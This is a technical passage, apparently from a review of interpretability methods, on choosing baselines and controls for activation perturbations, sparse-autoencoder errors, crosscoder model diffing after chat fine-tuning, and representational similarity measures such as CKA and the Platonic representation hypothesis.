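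The near-tie between the mixtures is also hard for the theory to explain, because a real mixture, unlike a random one, should concentrate on relatively few features. But Lee and Heimersheim used a later layer than the interim report and changed every token position instead of only the last. They also compared average KL divergences, which can hide differences in the shape of the curves.

The note doesn't dispute the plateaus, and other work supports them. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions where small changes hardly affect the output. The regions emerge during training and become sharper in larger models, so the architecture alone doesn't create them. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations out of SAE latents and gave them some of the statistics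 of real ones, but the artificial activations had no plateaus. These findings don't settle whether plateaus are a form of error correction. Heimersheim and Mendel warned that their result might only mean that GPT-2 behaves oddly on vectors unlike those it normally produces.

### Errors made by sparse autoencoders

The isotropic baseline had already made SAE errors look puzzling. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2's residual stream activations with an SAE's reconstructions. The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as when he moved the activations the same distance in an isotropic random direction. Gurnee called the errors pathological because SAE training penalizes all errors of the same length equally.

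Lee and Heimersheim repeated the test with random mixtures scaled to the length of the SAE's error, and the gap mostly closed. At layer 6, the errors of SAEs with different numbers of active latents produced nearly the same average KL divergence as the random mixtures, though the match was worse at some other layers. Much of the apparent pathology therefore came from comparing the errors with perturbations that have little effect on GPT-2's output.

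Sparse autoencoder errors are systematic, even though on average they don't do much more damage than a realistic random vector of the same size. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm.

The better baseline also weakened a claim in favour of SAEs. Pushes along the directions of SAE latents always had more effect than isotropic pushes, which earlier work had taken as a sign that the model uses those latents. Latents from some SAEs had more effect than random mixtures, but latents from others had less. Latents from sparser SAEs had the most effect. Latents from end-to-end SAEs had no more effect than those from ordinary SAEs, even though end-to-end SAEs learn to preserve the model's output and so might be expected to find the most influential directions. Lee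 and Heimersheim suspect that some end-to-end latents are closer to isotropic. If so, the test partly measures how well a latent lines up with the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not the latent is a real feature.

### Comparing directions with their own mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested a narrower prediction. If a model treats two directions as features, pushing its activations along either one should have more effect than pushing them equally far along a mixture of the two.

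They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, keeping their length fixed, and recorded the angle at which the change near the end of the network crossed a threshold. Let α₁ and α₂ be these angles for two perpendicular directions, and α the angle for a mixture of them, with φ setting the proportions. They fitted the exponent p in

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ removes differences in overall sensitivity, which had spoiled an earlier version of the test that used one threshold for all directions. Mixtures work as well as the pure directions when p = 2, but need a larger push when p is above 2. An exponent of 2 also limits the number of favoured directions to the number of dimensions, which is too few if features are in superposition.

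They tried three kinds of candidate feature. Contrastive directions are ordinary steering vectors computed from at least 30 pairs of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO directions come from a search for the perturbations that most change a later layer, and SAE directions are those of the most active latents. The random-difference directions are the strictest of the three controls because each is the average of 30 differences between unrelated real activations. Like Lee and Heimersheim's mixtures, they have a realistic covariance and leave out the activation under test.

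| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The effect is small but consistent. For two equally sensitive directions, p = 2.42 means that an even mixture needs a push about 6% larger than either direction alone. The mean p for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold, the source of the text and the measure of change, and when they tested five more models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. As they rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from 2.4 to 2.0. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6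 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them, so imperfect candidates could explain the low values in real models.

The random-difference control is still imperfect because its activations come from web text, while the contrastive pairs are short sentences written by a language model. The two therefore differ in more than whether the pairs share a concept. Randomizing the order within each contrastive pair, as Luo and colleagues did in their steering study, would give a control with the same sentences. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also report that when they searched for directions with a high exponent p, some of those they found didn't otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

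### Replacing a state with noise

Patching is an extreme kind of push, because replacing h with r is the same as adding r − h. It removes all of h, whatever r contains. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested how much of a patch's effect depends on r.

The prompts were sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The logit difference is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". For a period early in training, Pythia-160M scores the repeated name ("John" in this example) higher. The average logit difference was −0.753 at step 2,000 and +3.790 by the end of training.

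At layers 3 to 5, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the state at the second "John" with the state from a sentence that had "Alice" there instead. They repeated the test with a Gaussian vector, whose coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution, scaled to the length of the original state. The table shows how much these replacements, and Gaussian replacements at other positions, changed the logit difference.

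| Position and replacement | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John", state from the "Alice" sentence | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second "John", Gaussian vector | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First "John", Gaussian vector | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| "Mary", Gaussian vector | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Token after the first "John", Gaussian vector | −0.815 | −4.450 |

The Gaussian vector contains no information about any name but has almost the same effect as the intervention in the first row, so the change comes from losing the original state. With only the first row, a researcher might conclude that information about Alice corrects the early model. Early in training, something in the original state pushes the model towards the wrong name, but by the end the model depends on that state to choose the right one. General damage is unlikely to explain this reversal, since the effect changed sign only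 at the second "John".

Both replacements remove everything in the state at once, so the experiment can't show whether the name itself, the fact that it is a repeat, or something else matters. The information about Alice could still have had an effect that the experiment didn't measure, such as raising the score for "Alice", because the logit difference compares only "Mary" and "John".

### A patch that worked through an unused path

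A patch can also produce exactly the intended change and still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that copy only the part of an activation along one direction v, which has length one:

h′ = h + (v·s − v·h)v

Here s is the activation from the other run. The toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so its output equals x. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second is always zero, though changing it would change the output.

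Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. Patching the third value, which normally carries the signal, would give the same output. The patch succeeds because variation in the disconnected value activates the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. Some attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this to pick the other name. The feed-forward block of layer 8 lies between them, but earlier work had found that it contributed little. They used a gradient search to find a direction among the block's hidden units. Patching that direction cut the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching all the hidden units at once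 raised it by 8%.

The block has 3,072 hidden units and writes to 768 channels, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space can't affect its output. Removing the part of the direction in those dimensions reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. The researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after giving the block random weights.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that such directions reflect how networks distribute information, and that removing the disconnected part can make even a good direction fail. When they removed it from the direction of the third value in the toy network, the patched output was 1.8 instead of 5.

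The calculation behind that figure omitted a step the patching formula requires, which is rescaling the remaining direction to length one. With rescaling, the output is 5 again, but the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, whose single output depends on only one direction in the hidden space. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the block writes to hundreds of channels.

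Wu and colleagues' objection to the size of the effect is stronger. The patch moved the logit difference by almost half but flipped only 4.2% of the predictions, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that several components usually share a signal, so a shift that large from one of them matters. They also reported illusory directions for stored facts, such as the city the Eiffel Tower is in. Wu and colleagues note that each search used a single pair of facts, so the directions probably wouldn't work for others. The conference version of the original paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), lists Geiger as a co-author, so the two sides may have been closer than the exchange suggests.

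The two groups agree about the residual stream itself. Patching one direction after layer 8 flipped 74.8% of predictions in the original study and about 70% in the reply. In the original study, the patch changed the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after the researchers removed the part of the direction that the main name-copying heads don't read. Makelov and colleagues think patches are safer here because everything earlier layers compute at a token position has to pass through the residual stream there, so it can't bypass the patch.

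## Features that seemed new after chat training

An earlier version of the same model is a more specific baseline than a random direction. Developers usually make a chat model by training a base model further on conversations, so a feature that only the chat model has would seem to come from that training. Since 2024, researchers have searched for such features with crosscoders, sparse autoencoders that learn one dictionary for two models. In one pair of small Gemma models, about two thirds of the features that a crosscoder assigned only to the chat model were also in the base model.

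### How a crosscoder compares two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. A crosscoder takes both models' activations on the same token and computes a single strength f for each latent. It then rebuilds each model's activation with a separate set of decoder vectors:

base activation ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + constant

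chat activation ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + constant

A latent therefore fires equally strongly for both models, but it can add a long vector to one and a short vector to the other. The norm score compares the two lengths:

norm score = ½ [1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖)]

A score of 0.5 means that the vectors are equally long, and a score of 1 means that the base model's vector is zero. Researchers called latents with scores of at least 0.9 "chat-only". They reasoned that if the crosscoder doesn't need a latent to rebuild the base model's activations, the base model doesn't have the concept that the latent represents.

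But the length of a decoder vector also depends on the penalty that keeps the latents sparse. The original crosscoder minimises

squared errors for both models + λ Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding the two lengths encourages latents that belong to one model. Removing a base vector of length 0.1 next to a chat vector of length 1 cuts this penalty by 0.1 times λf. If the penalty treated the two as one long vector, the saving would be only 0.005 times λf.

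*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an early Anthropic follow-up by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reported signs of a problem with latents exclusive to one model. These latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired in unrelated contexts. The two models also had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents. The researchers reproduced this symmetry in synthetic data where both models had the same features but used them on different occasions.

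### Two ways to get a false chat-only latent

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways the sparsity penalty can produce a chat-only latent for a concept that both models have.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 3 to the chat model's activation and a vector of length 1, in the same direction, to the base model's. Let λ be 2, and let u be the length that the crosscoder rebuilds. For the base model, the cost is

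(1 − u)² + 2u = 1 + u²

which is lowest at u = 0. For the chat model, the cost is (3 − u)² + 2u, which is lowest at u = 2. The latent gets a norm score of 1, although the base model has the concept at a third of the strength. The true lengths would give a score of 0.83, below the cutoff for chat-only latents.

The second is latent decoupling, which can happen even if the concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose it has length 3 in each. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent or with two separate ones:

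| Description | Strength f | Base vector length | Chat vector length | Penalty (before λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 |
| A chat-only latent | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| plus a base-only latent | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The two descriptions reconstruct the activations equally well and each has a total penalty of 6, so the training loss does not favor the shared latent. The second description wrongly suggests that chat training removed one concept and added another.

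Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in their crosscoder, each made up of a chat-only latent and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. Both models have the concept in those cases, but they differ in when they use it.

### Testing the latents with latent scaling

Minder and colleagues' test, latent scaling, looks for the chat-only latent's direction in the base model's activations. It finds the multiple β of the latent's chat vector that best fits them:

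β(base) = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f(x) d(chat) − h(base, x)‖²

The sum runs over many tokens x. The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives β(chat). The ratio β(base)/β(chat) is near 0 for a truly chat-specific latent and near 1 for one that both models share equally.

To find out what went wrong, they also compute the ratio separately for two parts of the activations. The error ratio uses what remains after subtracting all the other latents' contributions, and the reconstruction ratio uses what the crosscoder rebuilds. The examples above would give these results, assuming for simplicity that the decoupled latents rebuild the concept exactly:

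| Case | Length in base and chat models | Norm score | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage | 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 3 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New in the chat model | 0 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The norm score is the same in all three cases, but the ratios separate them.

The researchers applied the test to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They compared the original crosscoder, called L1 after its penalty, with one trained using BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their vectors. They repeated the comparison on four other model pairs. In the table, a latent counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

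| Fine-tuned model | L1: latents exclusive to it | L1: false | BatchTopK: latents exclusive to it | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The share that passes depends on the cutoff. With a strict cutoff of 0.2, only 13 latents from the L1 crosscoder for Gemma's chat model passed, compared with 301 from the BatchTopK crosscoder. Intermediate ratios are ambiguous. A ratio of 0.5 could mean that the base model has the concept at half strength whenever the latent fires, or at full strength half the time.

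Latent scaling can also miss a shared concept because it measures only the chat model's direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction and that current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. If the base model stored the concept in a perpendicular direction, a decoupled latent would have a ratio of zero and pass the test. Training a probe on the base model's activations to predict when the latent fires provides a further check. If the probe succeeds, the base model has the information in some form, though the probe may only be detecting the input words.

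### What BatchTopK fixes and what it misses

BatchTopK keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of tokens, an average of 100 per token in the Gemma experiment. In the decoupling example, the shared latent takes one of these places and the separate latents take two, so sharing leaves room for another latent. Shrinkage also becomes less likely, because a short base vector now reduces the error without adding a penalty.

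Minder and colleagues then tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They took the base model's activation, added the chat vectors of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they split the top 3,176 latents in half by norm score. Near the start of a response, adding the higher-scoring half removed 50% of the KL divergence from the real chat model, while adding the other half removed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with high norm scores reduced the divergence no more than those with low scores, but ranking by latent scaling did identify the influential latents.

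The crosscoders captured only part of the difference between the models. Adding all the latents removed 59% of the divergence over full responses, and the part of the activation the crosscoder failed to rebuild was at least as informative. Some of the difference comes from the input format. About 40% of the chat-only BatchTopK latents fired mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those tokens alone worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the best half of the latents. *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* left the template out to give both models the same opening tokens.

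BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of the two models reduces it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK favours it over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one. The zeros in the table may therefore mean that the crosscoder missed small changes, so they don't show that medical or reasoning training added nothing.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested crosscoders on ten models with narrow fine-tuning, such as a model trained on false facts about baking. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders found latents that controlled the trained behaviour in only four or five of the ten (the paper gives both figures for the same setting). The paper's new method succeeded on all ten. It reserves some latents for differences between the original and fine-tuned models, and adds a loss term for the gap between their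 activations. The paper calls the other methods' failures to find such latents "false positives", but they are false negatives.

To check whether the method reports differences that don't exist, Kassem and colleagues also ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Their version of the norm score stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so no latent looked exclusive to either copy. This check is useful for catching bugs, but it is easy to pass because the two copies have identical activations. A harder test would compare two models fine-tuned on different samples of the same ordinary text, because the models would differ but there would be no new behaviour to find.

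These latents also worked in the original models. Steering the original model along the baking latent made it agree that professionals recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it otherwise rejected. Fine-tuning may therefore have made the model use a direction that already had this effect, rather than creating a new one. Minder and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires in different contexts.

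### A positive control with known training

A positive control needs a model whose training change the researchers already know. Minder also led *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which tested 33 such models without a crosscoder. The researchers ran each model and its predecessor on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens:

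δ = average of (h(fine-tuned) − h(before))

The researchers interpreted δ by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, to see which words came out, and by using it to steer the fine-tuned model. One Qwen model had learned to prefer cats from training only on number sequences. Its δ produced words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

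An AI agent that had these results and could ask each model five questions identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 questions but not the results. The researchers also replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along δ with the earlier model's component, which made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data. Doing the same along differences between random pairs of real activations had almost no effect in most models, so general damage from altering the activations doesn't explain the result.

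Removing the component improved the Qwen and Llama models' predictions on ordinary web text. The researchers see this as evidence of overfitting. Every training document was about the same subject, so a model could lower its loss by always favouring that subject, even where it was irrelevant.

The main objection, which the paper itself raises, is that narrowly trained test models are unusually easy to read, so success on them is weak evidence about ordinary chat training. The agent still identified the narrow subject about as well when the researchers compared a fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, so that δ also included the effects of chat training. Chat training on its own left little or no readable trace. Mixing the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary text reduced the agents' average grades to 2 out of 5 or lower, the level for identifying only the general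 topic. In one Llama model, even a tenth as much ordinary text removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

Newer methods keep the same basic control. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turns differences into sentences and uses only prompts that don't hint at the trained behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) passes δ through the base model's Jacobian lens to estimate its effect on later output. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares only the models' next-token scores, so a change that also appears there can't be an artifact of a learned dictionary.

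A method can find real effects of fine-tuning and still miss the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared an SAE method with a simpler one, in which a language model reads both models' answers. One test model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method detected this. Both instead reported shorter answers and occasional repetition, which were real but unrelated effects of the fine-tuning.

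### What an earlier model can control for

How much a comparison can show depends on what the two models have in common.

| Comparison | Usually the same | May differ |
|---|---|---|
| Base and chat model | Architecture, tokenizer, most pretrained structure, channels | Input format, activation size, amount of training |
| Successive product generations | The developer | Data, tokenizer, width, architecture, optimizer |
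| Checkpoints of one run | Architecture, tokenizer, data source, optimizer | Amount of training, learning rate |

A chat model starts from the base model's weights, so channel 1,000 normally has much the same role in both. The hybrid runs in Minder and colleagues' experiment depended on this. *Representational Inertia* (2026) found that inserting a base model's activations into its fine-tuned version can bring back the base model's behaviour. Massive activations and outlier channels also usually carry over, which makes the base model a good control for them. Chat training didn't create a pattern that is already in the base model, but a pattern found only in the chat model could still come from the template tokens or from further training of any kind. Fine-tuning the same base model on unrelated text would help separate these explanations.

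Even within a pair, a feature can change while its two decoder vectors have equal lengths. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) therefore also measures the angle between each latent's two vectors, which can reveal a shared feature that training has redirected.

Successive model generations are much harder to compare. A change of optimizer, as between DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Pro, can alter the outlier channels on its own. If the developer trained the new generation from scratch, its channels don't correspond to the old ones, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's is meaningless even when the widths match.

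Crosscoders can in principle compare models with different architectures because each model has its own decoder. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B after aligning text that the two tokenizers split differently. They reserved 5% of the latents for features exclusive to one model. One of Qwen's latents controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one of Llama's made it assert American superiority.

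Steering shows that these latents affect behaviour but not that they are exclusive to one model. The design forces the reserved latents to serve one model, so their number reflects a setting rather than a finding. In synthetic data, reserving latents recovered more of the truly exclusive features but usually produced more false ones too. For the real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken learned a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer each latent's direction, and checked whether steering had the same effect. If it didn't, the second model may lack the feature, or the map may have lost a direction with little variance.

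*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found the opposite error, in which the standard crosscoder overestimates what two models share when their activations are very different. Anthropic warns that one comparison can surface thousands of unique features, so researchers also need to correct for the number of features they search.

Comparing checkpoints of a single run avoids most of these problems and shows when a pattern appears. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on Pythia checkpoints taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. One latent, which detects the ending "-ists", had 45%, 41% and 14% of its total effect at the three checkpoints, so it mattered most early on. Checkpoints further apart gave more dead latents, so it is safer to compare neighbouring ones. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) also follows features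 through pretraining this way.

The same approach works during fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) measured activations on the same 100 test examples after every 400 training samples. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, instead took a dictionary trained on the original model and fine-tuned it as the model changed.

Knowing when a feature appears isn't enough to identify its cause. A feature might emerge halfway through training because the model has trained on enough text, the learning rate has fallen, or another feature it depends on has formed. Repeating the run from an earlier checkpoint on the same data, but with a constant learning rate, would test whether the falling learning rate was the cause.

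## The same pattern in another model of equal size

A base model and its chat version share a pretraining run, so a pattern found in both could still be an accident of that run. A model that another developer trained from scratch is a useful second control because it started from different random weights.

The two models should be about the same size, because size affects which patterns form and how similar two models look by chance. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of models that differed only in their random seed. The predictions became more alike early in training and then drifted apart. In larger models they slowly converged again, but in smaller ones they never did. A small model might therefore lack a pattern that larger models reliably share.

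### Centred kernel alignment

Because channels don't correspond between separately trained models, researchers compare how each model arranges the same set of inputs. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for this purpose:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X has one row per input and one column per channel of the first model, with each column's mean subtracted. Y is the same for the second model, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA, which runs from 0 to 1, is also the cosine between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the tables of dot products between all pairs of inputs in each model.

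Suppose three inputs have the activations (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in model A. Model B has the same points rotated by 90 degrees, which gives (0, 2), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Channel 1 has the values [2, −1, −1] in A and [0, −1, 1] in B, so its correlation between the models is zero. The correlation for channel 2 is also zero. But every dot product between two inputs is the same in both models, so CKA is exactly 1. This holds for any rotation R, because (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

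Stretching does change CKA. If model B instead tripled A's second channel, CKA would be 0.6, even though a linear probe could read the same information from both models. CKA gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance, so massive activations are a problem here too. If the inputs are tokens from many positions and both models have spikes at the first position, the same rows will dominate both tables, and CKA will be close to 1 even if the models have nothing else in common.

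### The claim that models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they train on different kinds of data. Its main measure, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the k other inputs most similar to each input in each of two models, then calculates the share of those k neighbours that the models have in common.

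Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as close together matched the images that the vision models represented as close together. They suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one.

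Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that size inflates some of these scores. Width does so because independent activations have a CKA above zero when the number of inputs is limited. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average for randomly paired inputs:

chance CKA = √(PR_A · PR_B) / (n − 1)

PR is the participation ratio, the measure of effective dimensions used earlier for cosines, and n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, chance CKA is about 0.01 for two layers with 10 effective dimensions each and 0.29 for two layers with 300 each. The chance level for nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

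Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 layer pairs and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score.

### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test. They shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image is paired with the wrong caption, and recompute the score. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and take the maximum again. After 200 shuffles they sort the 200 scores together with the real one, and the 191st of the 201 becomes the threshold τ for a 5% significance level. The calibrated score is

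s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

for a measure with a maximum of 1. A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if τ is 0.1, but only 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and captions. The widest models had eight times as many channels as inputs. The table shows how strongly each measure tracked the language models' capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Raw correlation | After calibration |
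|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All dot products | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | Positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Each input's 10 closest inputs | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Other measures of local neighbourhoods also kept their trend. A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seem to place the same inputs close together but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. The trend in CKA weakens to a correlation of 0.45, although they write that it disappears.

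Shi and colleagues think the calibration may have removed the trend. The shuffled maximum usually comes from the layers with the most effective dimensions, because these have the highest chance level. If that level rises faster with model size than the real score does, the calibrated trend can vanish or reverse. They tested this in four families of language models by measuring the rank correlation between model size and similarity to vision models.

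| Family | Raw CKA trend | Calibrated CKA trend |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Comparing only the middle layers or only the last ones left the calibrated trend with its original sign in every family. But calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which was not predicted. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. It is still unclear whether models converge in their overall geometry. An auditor can avoid much of the problem by choosing the layers in advance.

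How the activations are prepared can matter just as much. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each vector to length one. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping for BLOOMZ's middle layers, the CKA trend went from 0.70 to −1.00 and the nearest-neighbour trend from 0.84 to −0.92. Massive activations could plausibly explain this, because these comparisons average each language model's activations over all the tokens in a caption.

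Nearest-neighbour scores also depend on the number of inputs. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384, keeping k = 10, the median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The chance level fell by a larger factor, so the score rose from about twice chance to 14 times chance. Pairs of Pythia-410M models trained from different seeds scored about the same regardless of the number of images.

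*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models also agree on larger-scale structure. It compares spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the shortest possible links. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that two models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so comparing trees adds little to comparing nearest neighbours.

### Floors and ceilings

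Shuffling tests whether two models respond to the same inputs in related ways. Two untrained models with random weights can also pass this test, so a researcher needs their score as a baseline too.

Models with random weights can score higher on similarity than trained models. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. Pairs of trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while pairs with random weights had 0.864. The random pairs also scored higher on the nearest-neighbour measure. A CKA of 0.6 between two trained models is therefore no evidence that training made them alike. As with probes, the trained models may still share learned structure, since the random networks could be similar for another reason, such as prompt length.

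A ceiling is the highest score the measurement allows. One way to estimate it is to measure the same model twice, for example on two halves of the text, and compare the results. If the two results agree at only 0.8, a score of 0.75 between two models is close to the ceiling.

Khaous and Wisniewski used a floor and a ceiling in their study of speech models and vowels. Their main measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), is the rank correlation between two sets of pairwise distances. Random-weight models, the floor, scored 0.502 against the acoustic arrangement of the vowels. Simple spectral features scored 0.854 and pretrained models 0.900. The ceiling was the acoustic arrangement compared with itself, which scored almost exactly 1. On a scale from floor to ceiling, the spectral features are at 71% and the pretrained models at 80%, so most of the pretrained models' apparent success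 didn't require any learning.

The same raw score means different things for different measures. The last column shows where 0.85 would fall between the floor and the ceiling.

| Measure | Floor | Ceiling | Position of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.502 | 1.000 | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 0.667 | 1.000 | 55% |
| Procrustes | 0.826 | 1.000 | 14% |

Khaous and Wisniewski also measured the acoustic arrangement on two halves of the recordings, and the results agreed with a median reliability of 0.997. They warn that this check can't reveal a systematic error, which would affect both halves equally. They also found that picking each model's best layer accounted for 46% of the reported margin over single-layer baselines.

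### How much two training runs differ

A pattern missing from another developer's model might also be missing from the same model retrained with a new seed. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured this for individual neurons in five GPT-2 models. They ran 100 million tokens through each model and found, for every neuron in one model, the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the other models' neurons, and subtracted the correlations this produced.

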